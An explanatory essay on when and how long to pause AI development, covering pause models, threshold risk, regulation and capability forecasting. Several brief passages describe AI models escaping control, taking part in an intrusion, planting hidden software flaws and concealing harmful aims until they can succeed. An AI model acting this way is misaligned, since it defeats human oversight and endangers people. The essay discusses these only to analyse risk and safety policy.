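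In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five more years and 2 per cent after that. The first four months of a pause would therefore remove about 30 per cent of the remaining risk, and 16 months would remove 48 per cent. Another five years would remove only 12 percentage points more. The best pause lasts about nine months if the initial risk is 20 per cent, and 16 months if it is 50 per cent.

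If people could also bring AGI forward, the best plan at 50 per cent would be to build it immediately and then pause for the same 16 months. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

This plan works only if somebody can safely hold a finished AGI without launching it. Bostrom recognises that systems close to AGI might make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons. If these systems doubled the death rate, the nine-month pause would shrink to less than four months. If better medicine instead lowered death rates before the launch to the level expected after it, the 16-month pause would grow to more than six years.

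The value of a pause also depends on who pauses. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer use its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause ends on its own when a rival catches up. But he adds that it is unclear who leads now, and that any lead is only a few months. A worldwide ban could last longer, but it would carry a greater risk of becoming permanent.

He also tries a version in which nobody knows how dangerous the new system is. The initial risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. A pass barely distinguishes a system with a 10 per cent risk, which passes nine times out of ten, from one with a 20 per cent risk, which passes eight times out of ten.

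Even so, the tests improve the expected result in all eight scenarios, by between 0.06 and 3.6 per cent. If AGI is five years away, they lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. If AGI is available immediately, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk slightly, from 15 to 17 per cent. As in the scale-up model, testing is valuable partly because it avoids delays that turn out to be unnecessary.

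### Danger that builds up during development

In Bostrom's models, AI can cause a catastrophe only at the moment of launch. The economist Gan assumes instead that it can happen in any month of development. He divides the danger into step hazard and state hazard. Step hazard is the risk taken each time capability advances, such as when developers train a stronger system whose properties nobody knows. State hazard is the risk that builds up each month a model exists, for example because it might escape control while running.

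If a developer takes twice as long to make the same gains, the step hazard stays the same but the state hazard lasts longer. During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues. In one of Gan's examples, a rule that slows capability research raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

His formula for the hazard in a given month is

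hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards for this model and every later one.

Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to H = 0.12, which gives an 11 per cent probability of catastrophe. The probability is slightly lower than H because a catastrophe can happen only once.

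Gan applies this to the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. A developer's computing power doubles every six months, and the developer allocates 45 per cent of it to customers, 50 per cent to capability research and 5 per cent to safety research. At full speed the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent (H = 1.39). Progress accelerates because better models speed up the research, so three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

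The alternative is a plan he calls "learn-then-replay". For the first year the developer puts all its computing power into safety research, and capability stands still. It then follows the full-speed path one year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest.

This plan keeps the monthly hazard below a fixed limit and delays no advance by more than a year if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan's central estimate. The probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent at that minimum productivity and 2 per cent at the central estimate. If the research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the central estimate, no plan can meet both limits.

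Customers get no service for the first two and a half years and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five. Gan measures this loss against five uninterrupted years of full-speed progress, although in his scenario that path has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A regulator that could rule out safety research productivity below the central estimate could choose a shorter version, with 7.5 months of learning and a five-year loss of 4.1 per cent. Its risk would be 8 per cent if productivity were exactly at the central estimate. Evidence that safety research works well would therefore let the regulator keep both promises with a smaller loss to customers, but with more risk than after the full year of learning.

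As Gan says, all of these figures rest on judgement. The 75 per cent figure comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Lifland writes for. Forecasters at Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

The productivity of safety research is also a judgement. The AI Futures Project estimated that strict outside limits on each company's risk would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and calculates that each month of research would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard to give the same result. His model therefore cannot show that a pause would work, because it starts from an opinion about how well one would work. Bostrom's rates also imply that a pause of a little over a year removes about half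 the danger, but he chose those rates for illustration, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

### An early pause or a late one

Bostrom would pause late, when the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it. In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is at the very beginning. They differ mainly about when the danger arises. Waiting just before launch adds no danger if all of it comes at launch, but if development is itself dangerous, developers have already taken much of the risk by the time of a late pause.

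Gan gives the value of one month's pause as

v = mA − w

where m is the share of later hazard that a month of research removes, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model running. At the start of his scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. As development continues, less danger lies ahead and the current model becomes more dangerous to run. By month 16 of 18 the value is negative, and a pause adds more risk than it removes.

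A late pause might still be better if researchers learn much more from stronger models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He says studying them to solve today's problems would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. He calls current models an almost endless source of insight into how AI can go wrong.

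Gan tests this possibility with a 12-month pause that moves capability researchers' computing power to safety. Starting the pause immediately cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. An immediate start is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of the early safety knowledge also becomes useless for later models. In that case, the best time to pause is just after month 9, which cuts the risk to 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause.

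In this scenario, perfect timing therefore gains three percentage points over pausing immediately, while missing the moment can lose nearly everything the pause would have achieved. The moment is also easy to miss, because capability takes 15 months to cover the lower half of its range and only three to cover the rest. Gan finds that only pauses starting between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep monthly hazard within a looser ceiling of 0.15, so the developer would have to recognise a window of about ten weeks. An earlier pause would let too much of the knowledge fade, and a later one would start after the hazard had already passed the ceiling.

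Unlike an early pause, a late one therefore depends on a warning. Better research can make up for some missed warnings. In the scale-up model, if waiting raised pause effectiveness from 50 to 70 per cent, monitoring would need to catch 34 per cent of dangers, rather than 48 per cent, for a late pause to match an immediate one. But this assumes the danger does no harm before the warning. The July intrusion at Hugging Face, in which an unreleased OpenAI system took part, suggests this assumption is unsafe.

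Bostrom warns that if an early pause has no visible results, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause again when pausing would do more good.

### One or two years, or many

Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He wants to slow progress without halting it, because he thinks delay also does harm. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

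Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years. He doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe, even if AI speeds up their work. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than the time needed, so he concludes that a slowdown of that length probably requires an international agreement.

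Part of this dispute is about how far a pause should reduce the risk. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause in which safety research keeps its usual share of computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. By the same arithmetic, two years would lower it to about 18 per cent, and it would take nearly four to reach 5 per cent. A year or two would greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei says, but would not make it very small. If each month of research achieved half as much, two years would leave the risk at about 40 per cent.

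The rest of the dispute is about how fast safety research can go, and neither side has measurements that would settle it. Amodei argues that current models are much better to study, which is a good reason to expect faster progress than in 2023. Two years may still not be enough, because the methods would have to work on systems far more capable than the ones researchers can study now. Gan's learning plan reaches a low risk with a delay of only one year, but it requires giving safety research most of a developer's computing power throughout, instead of the usual twentieth.

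A pause can also delay AI progress by less time than it lasts. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it applied to every improvement from January 2027. Anthropic's 14-day trial period would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept to the trial period throughout. One estimate is that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Even if Amodei's more optimistic account of what safety research needs is right, these measures would provide only a small part of the time required.

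## Danger at an unknown capability level

A late pause depends on a warning, and whether one comes depends partly on how much capability increases between tests. Nobody knows where the danger threshold lies, so no developer can plan to stop just short of it. Economists have studied similar problems, mostly for pollution and fisheries. A simple version shows when being able to predict the next jump matters.

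### One leap or five steps

Suppose the danger threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten units of capability, and crossing it immediately causes a catastrophe, with no warning beforehand. A developer that advances five units in one jump has a 50 per cent chance of crossing it.

If it takes five steps of one unit instead, the first step has a 1 in 10 chance of crossing. If nothing happens, the threshold must lie in the nine units that remain, so the next step has a 1 in 9 chance, and the later ones 1 in 8, 1 in 7 and 1 in 6. The chance of getting through all five is

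9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 1/2

which is the same as for the leap. The danger depends only on how far capability moves, as with Gan's step hazard. Going slowly helps here only if people use the extra time to prepare safeguards.

Getting through one step safely doesn't make the next one safer. In this example the risk per step rises from 10 to 17 per cent, because the threshold must be somewhere in the range and each safe step leaves less of the range where it could be. The risk rises even if there is a 50 per cent chance that no threshold exists. The first unit then carries a risk of 5 per cent. After five safe units, the chance that a threshold lies ahead has fallen to a third, but the risk of the next unit is 6.7 per cent. A safe record is therefore only weak evidence about the next level.

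Small steps have an advantage if crossing the threshold does limited harm at first and the developer notices at once. A developer that crosses the threshold in a leap of five units ends up 2.5 units beyond it on average, compared with half a unit for a step of one unit.

### When a test can catch the danger in time

A warning band makes step size matter even when crossing is catastrophic. Suppose that tests reveal the danger whenever a model is within b units below the threshold, and that the developer tests its latest model after every step of size s. It gets a warning if one of its models lands in the band. The last model before the crossing is equally likely to be at any distance from the threshold between 0 and s, so

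share of crossings caught = min(1, b/s)

If the band is one unit wide, steps of one unit or less give advance warning of every crossing. Steps of two units give warning of half the crossings, and steps of five units give warning of a fifth.

This formula assumes that tests never fail inside the band, so b/s is an upper limit on the detection probability, d. More accurate tests can't raise that limit, because a developer that jumps over the band has no model in it to test. The developer can raise the limit by taking smaller steps, for example by training less ambitious models or testing a model at several points during training. It can also widen the band by treating weaker signs as a warning, but that causes more false alarms.

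### One large step among nine small ones

Real steps vary in size. A threshold is more likely to fall inside a large step than a small one, in proportion to its length, so the formula becomes

share of crossings caught = (mean of min(s, b)) / (mean of s)

The table applies it to four ways of covering 20 units of capability with a band one unit wide, assuming the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range.

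| Path | Crossings caught | Where the missed crossings fall |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty steps of 1 | 100% | None missed |
| Ten steps of 2 | 50% | Evenly across all ten steps |
| Nine steps of 1 and one of 11 | 50% | All in the large step |
| Four steps of 5 | 20% | Evenly across all four steps |

On the path with one large step, the tests catch only 50 per cent of crossings, even though they fully cover nine of the ten steps. The large step contains 55 per cent of crossings, and the tests miss ten elevenths of those. A developer that counted steps might think it was 90 per cent protected. The actual catch rate is barely above the 48 per cent that monitoring needed in the scale-up model's starting case.

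Ten steps of two units have the same average size and catch rate as a series in which one step is much larger than the rest. With equal steps, the missed danger is spread over every step, so no single pause can deal with much of it. With one large step, a single pause just before it covers 55 per cent of all crossings, including every one the tests would miss. The developer can time that pause only if it knows which step will be the large one. Otherwise it has to treat every step as potentially the large one.

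We can roughly estimate the value of this knowledge with the scale-up model's numbers. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a threshold lies somewhere in the 20 units, and an 80 per cent chance that there is none. As before, a catastrophe is a loss of 100, and a pause is a loss of 3 and halves the danger. Here, though, the pause halves the danger only for the next step, because the safety work applies only to the next model.

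After a clean test, a small step carries no danger and the large one carries a danger of 10 or 11 per cent, well above the 6 per cent that justifies a pause. A developer that sees the large step coming pauses once before it and relies on tests the rest of the time, for an expected loss of about 13. If it can't tell which step will be large, the danger in the first step is only about 1 per cent, too little to justify a pause. Relying on tests alone then gives an expected loss of about 15. Pausing before every step gives an expected loss of about 40, twice that of continuing blindly.

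Predictability therefore matters most when progress is uneven. A developer can rely on good tests without forecasting anything if every step is smaller than the warning band. But if some steps are larger, it needs to know which ones, and it can't learn that from a forecast of the average rate of progress.

If the safety work done in a pause protected every later model equally well, a single pause at the start would also give an expected loss of about 13, wherever the large step came. Unforeseeable jumps are therefore a reason to do safety research early, provided that its results still apply to much stronger models.

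### How far to go

Even with no warning, a developer has to decide when the next gain is no longer worth the risk. *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper, 1976), an early paper on this kind of decision, defines a catastrophe as an unforeseen event that cuts society's consumption to zero. The loss may be temporary, as with radioactive pollution from a nuclear plant, or permanent, as when society accidentally uses up a resource that has no substitute.

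Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, studied pollution that triggers a disaster once it passes an unknown level. They found a range of levels at which the best policy is to keep pollution where it is. A planner who ignored the risk would instead aim for a single level from any starting point. Keeping pollution steady is best within the range because raising it risks crossing the threshold, while lowering it gives up benefits without making anyone safer, since the current level has already turned out to be safe.

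Suppose that in the ten-unit example each new unit of capability brings a one-off benefit of 12.5 and a catastrophe is a loss of 100. At level x the risk of going further is 1/(10 − x) per unit, so the expected loss per unit is 100/(10 − x). This loss starts at 10 and rises to 12.5 at level 2, where it equals the benefit and a cautious developer should stop. A developer that has already raced to level 5 without harm faces an expected loss of 20 per unit. It should stop there too, but it has no reason to go back to level 2. Two developers with the same values and beliefs can therefore be right to stop at different levels.

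Other economists assume that a catastrophe can strike at any time, with a probability that depends on the current level of pollution or of a resource. This is closer to Gan's state hazard, and it gives people a reason to retreat as well as to stop. William Reed used this approach for forests and fisheries, and in 1994 he and Harry Clarke applied it to pollution. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) explains that the risk of collapse has two opposing effects, either of which can be stronger. Using a resource more gently makes a collapse less likely, but the chance of a collapse also makes the resource less worth saving.

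Polasky and colleagues compared a collapse with a shift to a worse system, such as algae taking over a coral reef. They found that the best response to the threat depends on two things.

| What the event does | Managers cannot affect its probability | Heavier use makes it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys the resource | Use it more heavily | Could go either way |
| Leaves the resource but slows its growth | No change | Use it more gently |

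Caution is clearly the better choice only when people can influence the danger and what they save will still have value after the disaster. A severe but survivable AI disaster, such as a wave of cyberattacks, meets both conditions. Human extinction is more like the collapse of a resource, so someone who thinks it is likely whatever people do could conclude that society should enjoy the benefits of AI while it can. But these models treat the loss of the future as lost income for the manager and leave out any moral duty to prevent extinction. They also assume that a resource recovers when people use it less, whereas pausing AI development does not make existing systems less capable.

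### Harm that appears long after the crossing

In the threshold examples so far, a developer that crosses the threshold finds out immediately. But a model might escape human control or plant hidden flaws in important software months before anyone is harmed. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, add such a delay. Their example is a skater on thin ice, which cracks first and breaks only later. In their model, the planner can't see the crack and learns about it only when the ice breaks.

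They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Let F be the original probability that the threshold lies at or below the highest level reached, and C the probability that the developer has crossed it but the harm has not yet appeared. The legacy is then

π = C / (1 − F + C)

In the earlier example, the developer leaps five units when the threshold could be anywhere in the next ten, so π is 50 per cent right after the leap. Suppose that crossing the threshold causes harm after a random delay averaging two years, and that harm which has not yet appeared is equally likely to appear in each new month. Then π is still 38 per cent after a year without harm, 27 per cent after two years and 12 per cent after four. If the delay averaged three months, π would be below 2 per cent after a year. A year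 without harm is therefore much stronger evidence of safety when the average delay is short.

The legacy also depends on how quickly the developer gained capability. If delays average two years, a developer that has gained one unit a year for five years has a legacy of 27 per cent, while one that gained all five units steadily over the past year has a legacy of 44 per cent. Both have the same capability and a perfect safety record, but the faster developer has spent much less time at each level. So when progress accelerates, a clean record becomes less reassuring, and the steps also get larger.

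A delay between crossing the danger threshold and the harm appearing also removes the advantage that small steps have when early harm is limited. If the delay averages two years, a developer that gains one unit of capability a year will be about two units past the threshold when the harm appears, and one that gains five a year will be about ten units past it. The same delay weakens Koh and Sanguanmoo's observation that more powerful AI systems have not caused significant harm since 2023, because most systems stronger than those of 2023 have been in use for less than three years.

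What a planner should do about a catastrophe that may already be under way depends on whether anything can still reduce the damage. In one of Liski and Salanié's two main cases, the planner should go on until the gain from one more unit equals

k × [(1 − π) × h × D + π × D′]

Here h is the risk of triggering a catastrophe per unit of capability, given that the planner has not already triggered one. D is the damage, and D′ is the extra damage for each additional unit of capability at the time of the catastrophe. The factor k is slightly below 1 because the harm comes later.

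If nothing can reduce the damage, D′ is zero and a large legacy makes the planner less careful. At level 5 of the earlier example, the expected loss from another unit is 20 if π is zero, more than the benefit of 12.5, so the developer should stop. If there is an even chance that the developer has already triggered the catastrophe, the expected loss falls to 10, because the same catastrophe can't happen twice, and the developer should carry on. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism, and it is rational under their assumptions.

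The advice changes if the damage rises steeply with the level at the time of the catastrophe. A planner with a large legacy should then lower the level, wait for the legacy to shrink and raise the level again later. In a simulated pandemic in which the health system may collapse, the best policy is a complete lockdown followed by a gradual reopening. A larger legacy makes the lockdown longer, but infections eventually return to their starting level in every case. This is a reason to pause temporarily even if no safety research is done during the pause, because time without harm is informative.

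For AI, the second case seems more plausible if people can contain a dangerous model before it does harm. Developers can withdraw a model or restrict what it can access, though nobody can recall one that has been released for download. Developers can also look for warning signs, while Liski and Salanié's planner sees nothing until the catastrophe. Their assumption about the delay before a catastrophe is more worrying. They treat every month without harm as equally good evidence of safety, but a model could hide harmful aims until it had a good chance of succeeding, so a long period without harm might show very little.

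### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

The company building the technology also usually knows more about it than the regulator does, and may gain more from taking risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo designed their adaptive speed limit for this situation. In their model, the technology is either good or bad, and scaling it up increases the benefit if it is good and the harm if it is bad. The company can never scale it back down. The company is at least as well informed as the regulator and more willing to take risks, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

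Using only its own information, the regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge. It then sets that path as a maximum and lets the company go slower. For example, it might allow two units this year, then raise the limit to four next year if the evidence is good or keep it at two if the evidence is bad.

A company that goes as fast as the rule allows follows the regulator's own plan. If it goes slower, it has probably learned something worrying or wants to be able to stop at a lower level. A company that likes risk more than society does will only turn down risks that society would also want to avoid. Its private knowledge can therefore improve on the regulator's plan but not make it worse, and the limit works even if the regulator doesn't have that knowledge. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), people learn only by developing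 the technology further, and the equivalent rule is a cap on its scale that changes as the regulator learns.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among rules with such a guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace. This helps a triggered pause, because a company has less reason to test the regulator's resolve if stopping will clearly be in the regulator's interest when the pause is triggered. The result still holds if safety work can turn a bad technology into a good one over time, even if this is harder at larger scales.

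Some of these assumptions fit AI well. Developers know their own models better than any regulator, and much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. But the guarantee protects the regulator only against not knowing what the company knows or wants, not against its own mistakes about where the danger lies. The theoretical model also includes only one company and no foreign rival that could ignore the limit.

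Choosing what to limit is harder still, because capability is what matters but a regulator can measure compute much more easily before training begins. A limit on compute keeps each capability step smaller than the warning band only if compute predicts capability. On the uneven path above, ten equal increases in compute could produce nine gains of one unit and one of 11, even though the developer obeyed the limit every time. If the limit were on tested capability instead, testing would reveal the violation only after the model existed.

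### Learning about harm by adopting a technology

Economists who study AI adoption usually ask how widely people should use a technology, not how capable it should become. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives at a random time. In their numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20 per cent, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. If none has happened by then, the probability falls to about 13 per cent after ten years and 8 per cent after 20.

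Each sector should adopt the technology once the gain from using it exceeds the expected loss from being unable to give it up. In the example, the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the adopting sectors can't switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt it sooner.

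In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore some of the damage to others. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

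Gans's model assumes that wider use makes people more likely to discover harm. If society can't reverse adoption, the model predicts that the chance to learn makes optimists more careful and some pessimists bolder. In the earlier example, the technology's possible damage is four times its benefit. With a 20 per cent chance of harm, someone who expected to learn nothing would adopt it fully, while someone who could learn would start at about 69 per cent of full adoption to limit the damage if the technology proves harmful. With a 26 per cent chance of harm, someone who expected to learn nothing would not adopt it at all, while someone who could learn would start at about 47 per cent.

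Gans recognises that laboratory tests can replace some of this experience. They work best for products that behave the same way in the laboratory as in use, as many physical products do. They are less reliable for effects that depend on how people respond, such as whether students stop trying when AI can do their assignments.

Both models suit decisions about where to use an existing AI system, because more time or more users can reveal its problems. They are less suited to decisions about training a stronger system, because the danger may appear only above a certain level of capability and may begin in the laboratory, before anyone adopts the system. Ten years without serious problems would be a good reason to use today's systems more widely, but would barely change the chance that the next large increase in capability crosses a dangerous threshold.

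## Forecasting capabilities before a model is trained

When AI capabilities advance unevenly, a developer needs to know which new model will bring a large jump. The earliest it could forecast this is before training the next model. If the forecast is right, the developer can learn that a model would be dangerous without anyone having to build it.

Developers usually forecast a large model's capabilities in two steps. They use a scaling law fitted to small models to predict the large model's loss, then estimate what a model with that loss will be able to do. Both steps introduce error, but most of it comes from the second.

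### A worked forecast

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and first trains three small models using the same method.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.200 |
| 10²¹ | 1.080 |
| 10²² | 0.984 |

Under the scaling law L = E + A/Cᵇ, every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap above the floor, E, by the same proportion. Here the loss fell by 0.120 and then by 0.096, which is 80 per cent as much, so each tenfold increase removes a fifth of the gap. If a fifth of the first gap was 0.120, the whole gap was 0.600, which puts the floor at 0.600 too. The third model is 0.384 above the floor, and the planned run is three tenfold increases further on:

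L = 0.600 + 0.384 × 0.8³ = 0.797

To turn this loss into a test score, researchers often use an S-shaped curve:

score = g + r / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here g is the score from guessing, r is the gap between that and the best possible score, L₀ is the loss at which models score halfway between the two, and k sets how steep the curve is. On a multiple-choice test with four options, g is 25 per cent. If r is 70 percentage points, k is 40 and L₀ is 0.80, the forecast score is about 62 per cent.

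Small measurement errors grow quickly through this chain of calculations. If the third model's loss had been measured as 0.990 instead of 0.984, the same arithmetic would put the floor at 0.720, the large model's loss at 0.834 and its score at 39 per cent. An error of 0.006 in one small run would therefore change the predicted score by 23 points. Developers limit these errors by training many small models and by extrapolating no further than they have to.

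A better loss forecast would not correct errors in the curve, though. All three small models score 25 per cent on this test, the same as guessing, so their scores contain no information about k or L₀. The developer has to take those values from other models, and they may not apply to this one. If L₀ is really 0.75, the large model will score 34 per cent even if the loss forecast is exactly right.

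Post-training then adds capability that the scaling law does not cover. Finally, someone has to judge what a given test score means for real-world harm.

### What OpenAI forecast about GPT-4

Loss forecasts can be very accurate. OpenAI wanted one for GPT-4 because it could not tune such a large run by trial and error. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it fitted a law of the same form to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. The forecast was highly accurate when tested on internal code that OpenAI had kept out of the training data.

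OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the hardest problems. A forecast of this kind needs problems that small models sometimes solve, but the abilities that worry safety teams are often absent from small models.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that many abilities show no such early sign. They called an ability emergent if models perform at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists some of their examples, including arithmetic with several digits, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Also in 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues warned that dangerous abilities might appear just as suddenly.

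Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness may come from how researchers score the tests. Many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that scores on such tests jump, while the probability the model gives to each correct token rises smoothly and predictably.

For example, suppose a task has ten steps, and a model must get every step right, with the same chance of success at each one.

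| Success at each step | All ten steps right | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 70% | 3% | 25% |
| 80% | 11% | 68% |
| 90% | 35% | 99% |
| 95% | 60% | Over 99.9% |

The first column shows steady improvement throughout, but someone who saw only the middle column would think that the ability appeared suddenly somewhere above 70 per cent.

### Why smooth progress can still do sudden harm

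This reply explains a good deal about test scores, but it doesn't settle whether to pause, because harm can be all-or-nothing too. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to reach a company's protected data may achieve nothing. In that case, the second and third columns measure the danger, and the first shows only how the model learns. An attacker who can try ten times goes from a 25 per cent chance of success to a 68 per cent chance while the model's success rate at each step rises by only ten percentage points.

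Smoother scoring can still help by making a jump foreseeable, but only if someone picks the right steps to measure in advance and knows how many of them an attack needs. If the attack has 20 steps instead of ten, 80 per cent success at each step gives only an 11 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A safety team could therefore measure each step perfectly but, by miscounting the steps, still misjudge when the whole attack becomes practical.

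Some jumps also appear under continuous scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested Schaeffer's explanation on two exam-style tests, using models at different points in their training. They measured accuracy, the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and the squared error of all its probabilities. All three scores, including the two continuous ones, improved sharply only after the loss had fallen below a certain level. Such a jump would be easy to forecast for anyone who knew that level, but researchers found it by comparing models on both sides of it. A developer about to train the most capable model so far can't make that comparison for a jump that no existing model has reached.

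Chance also affects which abilities a model acquires. Researchers have found that models of the same size, trained identically apart from their random starting values, can differ in whether they acquire a given ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that scores from such runs can fall into two separate groups, while the average over many models rises gradually. Suppose that a third of runs at some scale learn a skill and score 90 per cent, while the rest score zero. A perfect forecast of the average would be 30 per cent, which none of the models scores. A frontier developer typically trains only one large model, so even a perfect formula could give it only the probability that the model will learn the skill.

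*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirms this on Pythia, a family of openly available models, and finds that the moment in training when an ability appears is random too. The researchers could also bring out an ability before it arose naturally by altering a handful of attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier words to use. Inspecting a model's internals might therefore reveal a coming ability that its test scores don't yet show, though only once training has begun.

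### How often loss predicts a particular ability

Emergence is a bigger problem for forecasters if it is common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) measured how common emergence and other irregularities were across 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 tasks (39 per cent), performance followed a simple formula as loss fell. On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to tell.

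Only some of the remaining 61 per cent of tasks showed a jump, and only those resemble the danger that Ganguli described. On others, larger models did worse, which is a forecasting failure but doesn't make anyone less safe. The models were also much smaller than today's, and Lourie and colleagues expect that better techniques may solve some of these problems.

Their other results give more reason to doubt forecasts. Models trained on one collection of text seemed to learn a reading task faster than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but the order reversed when they measured it on computer code. Of ten tasks that two research groups had both studied, three showed different trends in the two groups' experiments. Performance on a test of common sense rose and fell irregularly in one group's experiments and followed a clean curve in the other's, partly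 because the groups had set up the test differently. A formula that fits one laboratory's results can therefore fail in another, so a developer has to check it on its own models.

Loss tracks ability much more closely if the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that the two then correspond even when developers change a model's size, its architecture or the way it splits text into tokens. A developer that only wants to scale up an existing recipe can therefore forecast ability from loss with more confidence. But improving the data is among the main ways to build a better model, and a developer that has done so can't count on the earlier relationship between loss and ability.

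### Newer methods

Much of the recent work tries to get information from small models that fail the test. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving the models hints, such as the first half of a worked solution or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. Even weak models then score above zero, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints get longer.

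More help turned out to have much the same effect as more compute. If half a solution raises scores as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, a small model with half the solution does about as well as a model a hundred times larger without it. Researchers can estimate this exchange rate from small models and then set the hint to zero to forecast a large one. In its simplest form, the formula is

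score = σ(β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃)

where C is compute, H is the amount of help, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the researchers fit the three β values. The version they used for forecasting also lets scores stay flat until an ability emerges and level off below 100 per cent.

The most detailed test used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast how well a model trained with 10²³ FLOP would do on school mathematics problems. As a hint, a stronger model with access to the solutions influenced the small models' choice of words. The forecast was within three points of the large model's actual score of 25.9 per cent. A standard scaling law predicted only about half the actual score, an error of 13 points, and including models trained with up to 10²² FLOP improved its forecast by just one point. Across several model families and three tests of mathematics and general knowledge,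 hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

This is a large improvement in the cases where ordinary scaling laws fail, and the standard law erred in the dangerous direction. But producing hints requires a correct solution or a stronger model. For an attack that no one has carried out, neither may exist, and writing out the solution could itself be dangerous. The main comparisons also leave out model families in which even the largest model scored zero, which are the cases where a forecast could have raised a false alarm.

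*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula with a small neural network that uses a model's test scores from the first fifth of a training run to predict the rest. The network also uses the model's loss on each of about 256,000 tokens, because two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different things. On 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the model's true future loss. The curve's errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar kinds of model as on new runs of familiar ones.

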